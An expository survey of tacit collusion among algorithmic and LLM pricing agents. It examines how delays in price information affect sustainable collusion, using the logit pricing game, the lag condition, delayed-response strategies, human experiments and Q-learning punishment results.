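# Delayed feedback and tacit collusion among AI pricing agents: do results from learning algorithms carry over to language models?

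## Pricing agents, tacit collusion and the forms that delay can take

Sellers collude tacitly when, without any agreement, they keep prices above the competitive level because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Economists have studied this among human managers since at least the 1960s, and more recently among pricing agents, programs that set a seller's prices without a person choosing each one. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped price roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Some pricing agents learn by trial and error over many thousands of periods. Others are large language models (LLMs), which read a market's history as text and reply with a price. Both types can end up charging high prices. A seller cannot retaliate against a price cut before finding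 out about it, so the age of the data these agents use ought to matter.

Suppose two sellers of similar goods both charge 1.92 for an item that costs each of them 1 to supply. In period 1, the first seller cuts its price to 1.66. Customers switch, and its profit rises by about 22% while the other seller's falls by about 40%. If each seller sees the other's price before setting its next one, the second seller can respond in period 2, and the gain lasts one period. If prices take five periods longer to reach the rival, the second seller can't respond to the cut until period 7, and the first seller gains for six periods. That longer gain might tempt a seller that wouldn't cut its price for a single period of extra profit.

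The effect of the five-period delay depends on why the first seller kept its price at 1.92. If it expected a cut to start a price war, a later response weakens that deterrent. But the seller may never have worked out that a cut would be profitable, or it may follow a fixed rule that happens to produce a high price. In either case, the delay should matter much less, or matter for some other reason.

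### The pricing game and its benchmarks

Most research on the subject uses one simulated market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made standard. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. In each period both post a price at the same moment, and customers divide themselves between seller 1, seller 2 and buying nothing. Seller 1's share of the customers is

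q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

and its profit is (p₁ − c) × q₁. Economists call this logit demand. The quality of each product is a = 2, the appeal of buying nothing is a₀ = 0, and the cost of supplying one unit is c = 1. The parameter μ = 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to customers. As μ approaches 0 the products become perfect substitutes, and a tiny price advantage wins nearly everyone.

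A seller that raises its price earns more on each sale but loses some customers to its rival and some to not buying. At the Nash price these effects balance for both sellers at once, so that neither gains by changing its own price alone in a single period. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, give the equation for it, which in Calvano and colleagues' notation reads

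p = c + μ × [ 1 + 1 / (1 + e^((p − a)/μ)) ]

The solution, about 1.47, is the competitive benchmark. If the two prices rise together, some customers stop buying, but neither seller loses any to the other, so the price that maximises their joint profit is higher. This monopoly price is about 1.92. Some papers shift the price scale. *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing* (Murthy and Pandey, 2026) sets the cost to 0 and the quality to 1, which lowers every price by 1 and leaves the market otherwise unchanged, so its benchmarks are 0.473 and 0.925.

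Researchers compare results using a collusion index that is 0 at the Nash benchmark and 1 at the monopoly benchmark. Murthy and Pandey compute it from prices, as (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price). Calvano and colleagues use the same formula with profits. Choosing prices or profits makes a real difference to the index value.

| Both sellers charge | Profit per seller | Index in prices | Index in profits |
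|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (Nash) | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 (halfway) | 0.304 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |

Profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens near the monopoly price, so sellers whose prices are halfway between the two already earn 71% of the extra profit. Murthy and Pandey put the usual gap between the price index and the profit index at 0.15 to 0.20. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, report 0.73 in prices and 0.86 in profits for the same set of Q-learning sellers. A reader who compares a profit index from one paper with a price index from another can therefore mistake a difference between measures for an effect of delay.

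Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while the profit index falls. Tran and Yu tested a small language model with no training in the market, and its price index was 13.1 while its profit index was −1.69. Small positive values of the profit index also need careful interpretation. Calvano and colleagues' sellers choose from a fixed grid of prices that does not contain the exact Nash price, and rounding that price up to the nearest grid point is alone enough to yield a profit index of about 0.12.

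### Punishment, and high prices that nobody enforces

The index measures where prices ended up, but economists judge whether a high price is collusive by what would happen if a firm cut it. Calvano and colleagues quote the economist Joseph Harrington's description of collusion as a "reward-punishment scheme" that gives firms a reason to keep prices up. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of markets in which different language models compete, likewise treats punishment followed by a return to the high price as the signature of tacit collusion.

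A seller's response to a rival's price cut counts as punishment when it goes further than current profit would justify and leaves the rival worse off overall. Some response is ordinary competition, because when one seller cuts its price, the price that maximises the other's current profit also falls. Tran and Yu calculate that in the logit game this price falls by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the cut, so a reduction of 0.03 or 0.04 in response to a cut of 0.10 is not punishment. Whether the rival is worse off overall depends on later periods too, and how much they count depends on the discount factor δ, the weight that a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Punishment does not require intent. A seller that mechanically copies its rival's last price can punish a cut, provided the copying leaves the rival worse off overall.

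High prices can also arise without any of this. A seller with no memory of past prices cannot punish its rival, because its next price cannot depend on what the rival did. Yet Calvano and colleagues point to early experiments by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which algorithms without memory or foresight held back output, and so raised prices, even more than farsighted ones did. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes one way this happens. Suppose a learner updates its estimate of how profitable the high price is only when it charges that price, and its rival was usually charging it too. The learner will then estimate that the high price does well. That estimate does not change while prices are low, and it eventually leads both sellers to raise them again. Calvano and colleagues also mention that statistical error can raise prices, because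 a seller that ignores its competitors when it estimates demand will think its customers less sensitive to price than they are.

Authors differ over whether to call such cases collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome (one above the Nash level) that learning algorithms produce without human design. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) calls high prices among memoryless learners "spurious" collusion. Here, "tacit collusion" always means prices that punishment sustains, and "supracompetitive" describes the price whatever keeps it there. The distinction matters because a longer wait for information weakens the threat of punishment, so delay should undermine tacit collusion. Delay may also affect high prices that don't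 depend on a threat, by changing what the agents learn from, but there is no general reason to expect those prices to fall.

### What the two kinds of agent remember

Q-learning works from a table. Each row stands for a situation, each column for a price, and each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiments a situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. After every period the algorithm revises one cell, the one for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

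new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much the latest experience counts. In each period, the algorithm either chooses the price with the highest value in the current row or explores by picking a price at random. The probability of exploring starts high and shrinks over time. At mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed about 850,000 periods on average before their choices settled. The algorithm retains only the table and that one pair of prices, so it can't detect a price cut made two periods ago unless the cut affected last period's prices.

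The term with δ allows such an algorithm to pass up a profitable price cut. Nisan and Zerah explain that it can learn that cutting leads to a period of low profits for both sellers. They contrast this with a large class of learners that come to avoid any price that has almost always earned less, at the time, than some other price would have. Two such learners end up close to the Nash price, as Nisan and Zerah proved for the logit game. Foresight makes collusion possible for Q-learning, and Calvano and colleagues found that their sellers do learn to punish price cuts.

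An LLM pricing agent can set prices without a table or prior practice in the market. In Fish and colleagues' design, the program sends the model a text in each of 300 periods, instructing it to maximise long-run profit. The text includes the product's cost, wording meant to deter the model from pricing above a certain ceiling, and a record of the last 100 periods showing all sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits. It does not include the demand formula. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program also has it write down its plans and insights, then pastes these into the next period's text. The model explains its reasoning, updates these notes and names a price. These agents quickly reached supracompetitive prices without being instructed to collude.

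LLM agents differ from Q-learning sellers in two ways that matter for delay. First, a Q-learning seller with a one-period memory holds a single pair of prices, while the LLM agent is given a hundred periods of price history and can in principle detect a cut long after it happened. Second, the weight on the future in Q-learning is a number in the formula, δ, which a researcher can lower to see the effect. The only guidance on this weight in the main instructions to Fish and colleagues' agents is the phrase "in the long run", so the instructions don't specify how the model should compare six periods of gain with a later price war, and it may never make the comparison.

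### Six forms of delay

"Delay" refers to several arrangements in this literature. The simplest is an observation lag, the number k of extra periods before a seller sees a rival's price. When k = 0, the seller sees that price before setting its own next price. A price cut therefore goes unanswered for k + 1 periods. The opening example has k = 5. Murthy and Pandey impose a lag of this sort on neural-network learners, each of which sees its rival's price from up to two units of time earlier.

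A seller may also face a reaction lag, where it sees a rival's price cut at once but cannot respond right away. Western Australia imposes such a lag by law. Under its FuelWatch scheme, in force since 2001, petrol stations all change their prices at the same time once a day, as Conjeaud and colleagues describe. A station that notices a rival's cut in the morning has to wait for the next change.

Under asynchronous updating, sellers change prices at different moments. Conjeaud and colleagues give each of two Q-learning sellers a random clock and vary the probability that both reprice together, from 0 (independent clocks) to 1 (always simultaneous). In research on Q-learning, including *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, "asynchronous" can also describe an algorithm that updates only the value of the price it charged. Findings about one kind of asynchrony have no bearing on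 the other.

Information can arrive on time but still be imprecise. In one version of Conjeaud and colleagues' experiment, a seller learns only the average price its rival has charged since the seller last changed its own price. In another, it sees the rival's current price.

Profit figures can also arrive late. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests an LLM agent that decides only every 25 periods. The agent assigns probabilities to possible prices, the program draws the next 25 prices from them, and the agent then reads a summary of how those prices did. It therefore learns the result of the first period in each block only after all 25 periods are over.

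In the most extreme case, sellers never use rivals' prices and learn from their own prices and sales. In the simulations in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), such sellers' prices end up anywhere from near-competitive to near-collusive, depending on how noisy demand is and how much the sellers experiment.

### Why a result about one form may fail for another

An observation lag and a reaction lag of the same length delay the response to a price cut equally, so they appear interchangeable in a simple calculation of whether the cut is profitable. However, a reaction lag also prevents the seller who cut from raising its price before its next turn, and all the sellers know this. Calvano and colleagues note earlier theory and laboratory work suggesting that commitment to a price can help sellers coordinate, which would work against the way delay weakens the threat of retaliation.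 Asynchronous updating involves some of the same commitment, since each seller keeps its price until its next update, and it adds uncertainty about when that update will come. In Murthy and Pandey's experiment, most of the fall in prices came from switching to random update times, before they added any observation lag. Attributing the combined fall to late information would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the observation lag.

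A seller that sees its rival's prices late may still get an earlier sign of a price cut from its own sales. In the opening example, the second seller's share of customers drops from 36% to 22% in the same period as the cut. If demand is steady and its sales figures are prompt, the seller can suspect a cut and retaliate five periods before the price data confirm it. When sales figures are prompt, a lag in observing prices may therefore have much less effect than the value of k suggests. The seller loses this early sign if its profit figures are also delayed, or if demand is noisy enough that a bad period could be chance. Studies of late prices need to report what the agents knew about their own sales, because the actual delay in their information depends on it.

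Averaging past prices causes a different problem, because it can hide a brief price cut. A one-period cut from 1.92 to 1.66 lowers a 20-period average by 0.013, roughly a third of the gap between neighbouring prices on the grids that Calvano and colleagues and Conjeaud and colleagues use. If a program then rounds the average to the nearest grid price, the cut may disappear. Waiting longer would not reveal it, so this case should be compared with one in which the seller never sees the price. Conjeaud and colleagues found that when sellers ran on independent clocks, high prices survived if the sellers saw each other's current price but mostly collapsed if they saw only the average.

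LLM agent designs tend to combine several forms of delay. Bichler and colleagues' 25-period agent reacts late, gets its profit figures late and in summary, and does not see its rival's price. Any of these could explain a difference in behavior between it and an agent that reprices every period with full information. A Q-learning seller uses an old price as a label for a row in its table and learns what that row is worth whether or not the price is current, but an LLM reads the price in a text. If the text dates the price, the model can take into account what the rival may have done since. If the price is undated, the model may well treat it as today's price, and an experiment would then measure the effect of a misleading prompt along with the effect of the lag.

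## Calculating how much delay collusion can survive

Economists first studied late information about prices as a problem of secret discounts. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) pointed out that a firm earns more by secretly breaking a price agreement than by keeping it, so enforcing the agreement mostly means detecting price cuts. If firms detect cuts "only slowly and incompletely", he expected them to settle for prices not much above the competitive level, or to collude only in the parts of the market they can watch well.

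Stigler treated detection as a probability. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about a discount from any one customer, it has a 63% chance of hearing about it when 100 customers get the discount and is almost certain to hear when 1,000 do. A firm can also detect discounts by counting the customers it loses. In a market with two sellers and 20 buyers, where 95% of buyers normally return to their usual seller, Stigler calculated that a secret price cutter could gain about 7% in sales before its rival became suspicious. With 400 buyers it could gain only 1.5%, because chance matters less in a large group.

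The calculation below covers only the "slowly" problem, where the rival is certain to see a price cut, but late. The "incompletely" problem, where the rival may never notice the cut, needs a separate calculation.

### The lag condition

*Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) derives a condition for collusion when firms see price cuts late. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and each earns πC per period. A seller that cuts to its most profitable price while its rival still charges the monopoly price earns πD. When both charge the Nash price, each earns πN. Once the rival detects a cut, both sellers charge the Nash price forever. This threat is credible because neither seller would gain by changing its price alone.

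With an observation lag of k, the seller that cuts earns πD for k + 1 periods and πN in every period after that. The two streams of profit, discounted to the present, are

keeping the price: πC / (1 − δ)

cutting it: [ (1 − δ^(k+1)) × πD + δ^(k+1) × πN ] / (1 − δ)

and keeping the price is at least as profitable when

δ^(k+1) ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN)

The numerator on the right is what the cut gains in one period. The denominator is how much the cutter's profit drops once punishment starts. The left side is the weight the seller gives, when considering a cut, to profit in the first period of punishment. The lag appears only there, as an exponent, so each extra period of delay weakens the threat of punishment by the same proportion.

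In the logit market of the previous section, the most profitable cut from the monopoly price of 1.92 is to 1.66. The three profits are πD = 0.4117, πC = 0.3375 and πN = 0.2229, so the ratio is 0.0742 / 0.1888, or 0.39. Sellers who see each other's prices without a lag can sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least 0.39. With the five-period lag of the opening example, δ must be at least 0.86, the sixth root of 0.39.

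Calvano and colleagues set δ to 0.95 in their main experiments. At that value, a price cut can go unanswered for 18 periods before it becomes profitable. The limit is 8 periods at δ = 0.90 and 92 at δ = 0.99. Overgaard and Møllgaard quote the economist Jean Tirole's remark that "the threat of a punishment operates only if the punishment comes fairly soon". In this market, the punishment can come many periods later and still deter a cut, unless the seller is impatient.

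Eighteen periods last less than a day if sellers reprice hourly, and about four months if they reprice weekly. The value of δ should also change with the length of the period. If interest at 10% a year were the only reason to discount future profits, a price cut would have to go unanswered for nearly ten years to be profitable, whatever the length of a period. But sellers also discount because a rival may leave, or a new product may replace theirs, before the punishment has cost the cutter much. A 5% chance each period that the market will end would by itself lower δ to 0.95.

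### Temporary punishments and lower prices

Punishment doesn't have to last forever. Suppose the sellers charge the Nash price for L periods and then return to 1.92, and suppose they treat everything the cutter did before its rival noticed as a single offence. The cut is then unprofitable if

(πD − πC) × (1 − δ^(k+1)) ≤ (πC − πN) × δ^(k+1) × (1 − δ^L)

The left side is the gain over the k + 1 unanswered periods, and the right side is the loss over the L periods of punishment. Both sides omit a common factor of 1 / (1 − δ). The table gives the patience required for permanent punishment to work and, for sellers with δ = 0.95, the shortest temporary punishment that works.

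| Observation lag k | Periods a cut goes unanswered | Lowest δ, permanent punishment | Periods of Nash pricing needed at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.91 | 12 |
| 14 | 15 | 0.94 | 28 |
| 17 | 18 | 0.949 | 80 |
| 18 | 19 | 0.952 | no length is enough |

For short lags, the punishment has to last about as long as the cut went unanswered. As the lag approaches the limit, the required length rises steeply. Sellers that always punish for five periods can deter a cut that goes unanswered for five periods but not one that goes unanswered for six, even though a longer punishment would work. Predicting how a lag will affect a particular pair of sellers therefore requires knowing how long they punish as well as how patient they are.

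When the lag is too long to sustain the monopoly price, sellers can still collude at a lower one, as Stigler expected. At a common price of 1.70, roughly halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, the best cut gains 0.017 per period, less than a quarter of what it gains at 1.92, but sellers would still lose 71% as much from a return to Nash pricing. With δ = 0.95, collusion can survive even if a cut goes unanswered for 26 periods at a common price of 1.80, or 34 periods at 1.70. Closer to the Nash price, the gain from cutting shrinks faster than the loss from punishment, so sellers can sustain some price above Nash at any fixed lag. Once the lag passes the 18-period limit, lengthening it should therefore lower prices gradually rather than send them straight to the Nash price.

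The condition shows which prices sellers could sustain. Many pricing patterns satisfy it, always including charging the Nash price in every period. Overgaard and Møllgaard stress that firms still have to reach a shared understanding of which pattern to follow, and the calculation doesn't explain how they would.

### Delayed-response strategies

So far, both sellers have known exactly how late each price would arrive. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) let news arrive after random delays and hide each player's arrival times from the others. They prove that sufficiently patient players can still cooperate by deliberately waiting before they respond.

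Suppose every price reaches every seller within K periods. The sellers divide time into K + 1 interleaved games, which Fudenberg and colleagues call threads. If K = 2, the first thread consists of periods 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second of periods 2, 5, 8, and the third of periods 3, 6, 9. A seller choosing a price in period 7 considers only periods 1 and 4, and ignores even price cuts it has already seen in other periods. By the end of period 6 all sellers have seen the prices from period 4, so in period 7 they respond to the same history.

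Within a thread there is effectively no lag. But the next round of the thread comes K + 1 periods later, so a seller weights its profit by δ^(K+1) instead of δ. If δ₀ is the lowest discount factor that sustains a price without a lag, sellers using threads need

δ ≥ δ₀^(1/(K+1))

which is the (K + 1)th root of δ₀. In the logit market δ₀ is 0.39, so with K = 4 the sellers need the fifth root, 0.83. This is also the table's figure for a fixed lag of 4. The two methods agree because both make the cutter wait K + 1 periods for its punishment. If news usually arrives much sooner than the maximum, though, waiting gives up the chance to punish early, and sellers who could coordinate on a faster response would need less patience.

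Some very simple pricing rules produce threads, so real sellers could form them without planning to. For example, if two sellers each choose a price based only on the prices from K + 1 periods ago, and K = 2, then prices in period 7 depend on those in period 4, which depend on those in period 1.

The proof requires each signal to come with the period it refers to, as it does in Fudenberg and colleagues' model. They remark that it isn't clear how players would interpret undated signals when they expect behavior to change over time. A seller that receives an undated low price can't tell which thread the price cut belongs to.

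If every price arrives within K periods, it doesn't matter that the lags are random or that sellers don't know when their rivals received the news. Without such a maximum, some news will arrive after the next round of its thread has begun, however far apart the rounds are. One seller may then know about a price cut without the other knowing that it knows, and the two no longer respond to the same history. Fudenberg and colleagues show that two patient players can still cooperate if their information is almost perfectly accurate when it arrives. For less accurate public signals, the players in their proof send each other messages every period and return to Nash behavior if the messages disagree. Sellers who collude tacitly don't exchange such messages, so this second result doesn't apply to them.

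Some sellers may also get their information sooner than others. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, analyzes a three-player game in which each player earns 3 if all cooperate, a lone defector earns 4, and each earns 1 if all defect. When everyone sees everyone else's choices promptly, cooperation requires δ of at least 1/3. If players 1 and 3 see each other's choices one period late, but player 2 sees both promptly and they see player 2 promptly, the requirement rises to 0.414. If all three saw each other's choices one period late, the lag condition would put it at 0.577. The requirement is lower with a prompt player 2 because its immediate retaliation cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 2 while the remaining player is still unaware. Kinateder shows that if at least one other player sees each player promptly, the requirement in this game never exceeds 1/2,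 however late everyone else is. A single well-informed rival can thus provide much of the enforcement, and the average lag in a market may be a poor guide to how safe a price cut is.

### When late information helps sellers collude

These results assume that the delayed price information is accurate or very nearly accurate. If sellers must instead infer price cuts from noisy evidence, such as their own sales or a fluctuating market price, a delay can make collusion easier.

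*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 at the same odds has good reason to think the die is unfair. Both lose 40% of their rounds, but the excess over the expected number is about 1.5 standard deviations in 50 rounds and nearly 7 in 1,000. Similarly, a seller has much better reason to rule out bad luck after a year of poor sales than after a few days.

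In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed how firms could collude on evidence of this sort. Their firms can't see each other's output, only a market price that also moves with chance. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) describes how firms in this kind of arrangement hold output down until the price drops below a critical level, then fight a price war before returning to collusion. Since weak demand can also push the price below that level, wars break out even when nobody has cheated. Firms can't avoid these false alarms, because a firm that expected its rivals to excuse every low price would overproduce. Deterring cheating therefore costs the firms the profits they lose in needless price wars.

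Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguished three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which players must stick to an action, and a shorter lag before players receive the accumulated information. When players observe each other perfectly, all three have the same effect. When the information is noisy, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but shortening the period or the lag makes it harder if the interest rate is already low. Patient partners can therefore do better when they receive noisy reports in batches than when they receive each report immediately.

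The reason is clearest in a formula from Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*. They study a single firm that is tempted to skimp on quality, while its customers rely on noisy public reports about past goods. The firm earns 1 per period if it works hard and customers buy, and skimping gains it an extra G. A bad report appears with probability x if the firm worked hard and with the higher probability y if it skimped. For a sufficiently patient firm, the best sustainable average payoff is

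1 − [ 1 / (1 + W) ] × G / (y/x − 1)

where W is the expected discounted waiting time before the first report arrives. Suppose G = 0.5, x = 0.1, y = 0.4 and δ is close to 1. The best payoff is then about 0.83 with immediate reports, 0.92 with a lag of one period and 0.97 with a lag of four. The firm stays honest only under a threat of punishment, and honest firms sometimes suffer that punishment because of an unlucky report. When reports come late, one threat can keep the firm honest over several periods, so it bears the cost of mistakes less often. Variation in the lag works against this. If half the reports arrive at once and half arrive two periods late, the average lag is still one period but the best payoff falls from 0.92 to 0.90.

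Sannikov and Skrzypacz study the opposite case, in which information and responses both become very fast. Two firms sell identical goods and can change their output at short intervals. Noisy news arrives continuously, without sudden events, and depends only on the firms' total supply. As the interval shrinks, each decision about whether to start a price war rests on less evidence, and false alarms eventually cancel out all the gains from collusion. Very long intervals also hurt collusion because a cheater has more time before anyone can respond, so the most profitable interval lies somewhere in between.

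Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why firms can't sustain collusion by ignoring news until enough has built up to avoid false alarms. A firm that sees good figures halfway through the waiting time knows that a price war has become unlikely, so it can safely overproduce. If the figures are bad, it expects its rival to help prevent the war by cutting output. Knowing this in advance, both firms overproduce from the start. A real lag avoids the problem because neither firm has early figures to act on.

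The cartel of producers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, seems to have found a way to slow the flow of information to its members. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, the cartel first tried to hold a target price, but prices fell and the members could not tell who was responsible. They then had their trade association collect each company's output figures once a month, and any company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The monthly figures gave the firms more evidence at a time and also showed which company had sold too much.

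A lag doesn't help sellers collude in the standard pricing simulation. Demand there isn't random and each seller sees its rival's exact price, so a lag has no false alarms to prevent and can only weaken the threat of retaliation. A lag might help sellers who must judge their rivals by their own fluctuating sales, as many real firms do. The result about very fast moves is harder to apply to online retail, where posted prices usually show which seller cut its price.

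### Experiments with people

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) tested how the speed of response affects cooperation between people. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. Each earned points at a rate of 10 if both cooperated and 4 or 8 if both defected. A player who defected alone earned 14 or 18, while the other earned nothing. In some sessions, players could switch at any moment and saw each other's switches almost immediately. Others divided the minute into eight equal parts, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of each part. In a third set of sessions, players made a single choice for the whole minute.

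The median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% when players could switch freely, 25% when play was divided into eight parts, and zero when players made a single choice. In the free-switching sessions, players took a median of 0.62 seconds to respond to a defection. Defections before the last ten seconds were usually brief tests or mistakes, and 85% of the pairs involved went back to cooperating.

Friedman and Oprea then divided the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 parts, using the payoffs of 18 for defecting alone and 4 for mutual defection. With 2 or 4 parts, cooperation never became established. With 60 parts, it came close to the level under free switching. Between these extremes, cooperation fell almost in a straight line as the parts grew longer. This matched a formula they had derived beforehand, which predicts a cooperation rate of 1 − √2 × 18τ / (10 − 4), where τ is the length of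 one part as a fraction of the minute. For eight parts the formula gives 47%, and the median rate in the earlier eight-part sessions with these payoffs was 50%.

The steady decline in cooperation is not clear evidence against the lag condition, which allows full cooperation up to a limit, because these games ended at a known time. In theory, a known ending should rule out cooperation at any speed, since players have no reason to cooperate at the very end, so they have none just before it, and so on back to the start. Friedman and Oprea explain their results by assuming that people accept small losses. A player who keeps cooperating until the other defects loses very little if it can respond quickly, while a player who defects too early may lose a lot. The length of the lag matters relative to the whole interaction, and an eighth of the game is a very long lag. The design also changed both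 how soon players saw each other's choices and how often they could act on them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an observation lag.

People's behavior under noisy information supports the theory less strongly. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012) had 96 students play a market game based on Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model. Pairs of players chose a high or low output and saw only a noisy price. One player's switch from low to high output lowered the expected price by 1, while chance alone moved the price by at least that much 44% of the time. Players could change their output every period, every second period or every third period, and Bigoni and colleagues set the game's parameters so that collusion was an equilibrium only when players could change output every second period.

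Overall, the players chose the low, collusive output 25%, 25% and 21% of the time in the three conditions, with no significant difference between them. Over seven repetitions with new partners, collusion declined among players who could move every period or every third period but held steady among those who could move every second period. By the last two repetitions, players who could move every second period colluded most, as predicted, although their lead over those who could move every period was not statistically significant. People seem to grasp quickly that a slow response makes cheating attractive, but frequent false alarms seem to wear down their cooperation only with experience, if at all.

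The lag condition gives a prediction that experiments on pricing agents can test. If two patient sellers (δ = 0.95) see each other's exact prices a few periods late and know the length of the lag, the lag alone should not break their collusion. They may need to punish price cuts for longer, but they can sustain the monopoly price as long as no cut goes unanswered for more than 18 periods. If prices fall at much shorter lags, the likely explanations are that the sellers punish cuts too briefly, that they never learned to punish them at all, or that late data interfere with their learning.

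## How Q-learning sellers learn to punish price cuts

A Q-learning seller starts with no information about how its rival responds to price cuts. It has to learn this from its own profits, updating its table of estimated values one cell at a time. A price war can deter a cut only after these updates have carried the losses back to the cell for that cut, and an observation lag makes this harder.

### One update in numbers

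After each period, the seller applies the update rule from the first section, which moves the value of the price it has just charged towards the profit it earned plus δ times the best value in the new situation. Calvano and colleagues use a learning rate α of 0.15 and a discount factor δ of 0.95 in their main experiment. Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.93, the available price closest to the monopoly price. Each earns 0.3375 per period, and earning that forever is worth 0.3375 / 0.05 = 6.75. One seller's table overstates the value of cutting to 1.66, putting it at 6.90, so the seller cuts and earns 0.413. In the new situation, the seller last charged 1.66 and its rival last charged 1.93. If low prices have followed this situation before, the best value in its row may have fallen to 6.40. The seller then revises the value of the cut to

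0.85 × 6.90 + 0.15 × (0.413 + 0.95 × 6.40) = 6.84

After two more cuts with the same result, the value of cutting falls to 6.74. Keeping the price at 1.93 now has a higher value, so the seller stops cutting except when it explores.

The price cut earned more than usual, but its estimated value fell because the Q-table row for the situation after the cut already held low values from earlier price wars. Q-learning links a cut to its punishment indirectly, by passing low values back from one situation to the one before it.

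### How trained sellers respond to a cut

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions with 15 possible prices and a memory of one period. In period t, each seller picked a random price with probability e^(−βt), where β was 0.000004. This probability fell from 100% at the start to 14% after 500,000 periods and 2% after a million. Random choices alone took a seller to each cell of its table about 20 times. A session ended once the best price in every row of both tables had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Sessions lasted between 400,000 and several million periods, depending on how quickly the probability of a random price fell.

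The average profit index was 0.85 and ranged from about 0.70 to 0.90 across other learning rates and exploration speeds. In 64% of sessions, both sellers settled on constant prices, though often not the same price. In the rest, prices cycled, usually between two pairs of prices. In about half of all sessions, neither seller could have gained by switching strategies. On average, sellers gave up 0.2% of their profit by not responding optimally to each other.

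To find out why neither seller undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of the trained sellers to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their tables again. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, whether the first seller had cut to 1.74 or to 1.43. Against a price of 1.74, the rival would have maximised its current profit by charging about 1.59, so it cut further than current profit would justify. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

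After a small cut, both sellers charged less than the cut price before prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be hard to explain if prices were simply drifting back to their resting point. They also removed the conditions that punishment requires. Sellers with no memory earned only slightly more than the price grid alone would produce, and sellers with a memory but a δ of only 0.35 had a profit index of 0.16. These results are good evidence that price wars sustain much of the high price in this design.

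The price wars were milder than in the previous section's lag condition. Prices stayed well above the Nash level, and no seller learned to punish forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that a strategy of permanent punishment couldn't last while the sellers were exploring, because a random price would eventually start an endless price war. Short punishments can deter a price cut that goes unanswered for one period, but may be too weak to deter one that goes unanswered for several.

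### Alternating moves and noisy prices

Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two sellers of identical goods that take turns choosing one of seven prices and keep each price for two periods. Each seller's table has a row for each price the rival might currently charge and a column for each price the seller can choose, so it has only 49 cells. In 667 of 1,000 runs the sellers reached a collusive equilibrium, and in 241 of those they charged the monopoly price. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in these 241 runs, the cut set off a price war that cost that seller more than it had gained, and prices returned to the monopoly level after a few periods.

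With 25 possible prices, Klein's sellers almost never reached an equilibrium. Prices fell step by step until one seller jumped back to a high price and the undercutting began again. Average profits still exceeded the competitive benchmark, but the seller that made the jump lost profit each time.

Klein's sellers have to wait their turn, but the rival's price is still in force when they respond. A Q-table with one row for each current rival price is therefore enough. A seller with an observation lag responds to a price that its rival may already have changed, so Klein's result doesn't show that such a seller could learn to collude with an equally small table.

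*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested sellers in a version of Green and Porter's market, described in the previous section. Each seller chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price, which also moves with random demand. The profit index was 0.76, compared with 0.84 when sellers saw each other's output and demand was steady. After allowing for the direct effect of unsteady demand, the paper attributes a loss of about 9 percentage points to the poorer information. With larger swings in demand, the loss was about 17 points.

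These sellers fought price wars after either overproduction or weak demand, as theory predicts. They remembered only one period, so they couldn't count how long a war had lasted, but they learned to respond less strongly as the price recovered. Each round was therefore milder than the last, until the war ended.

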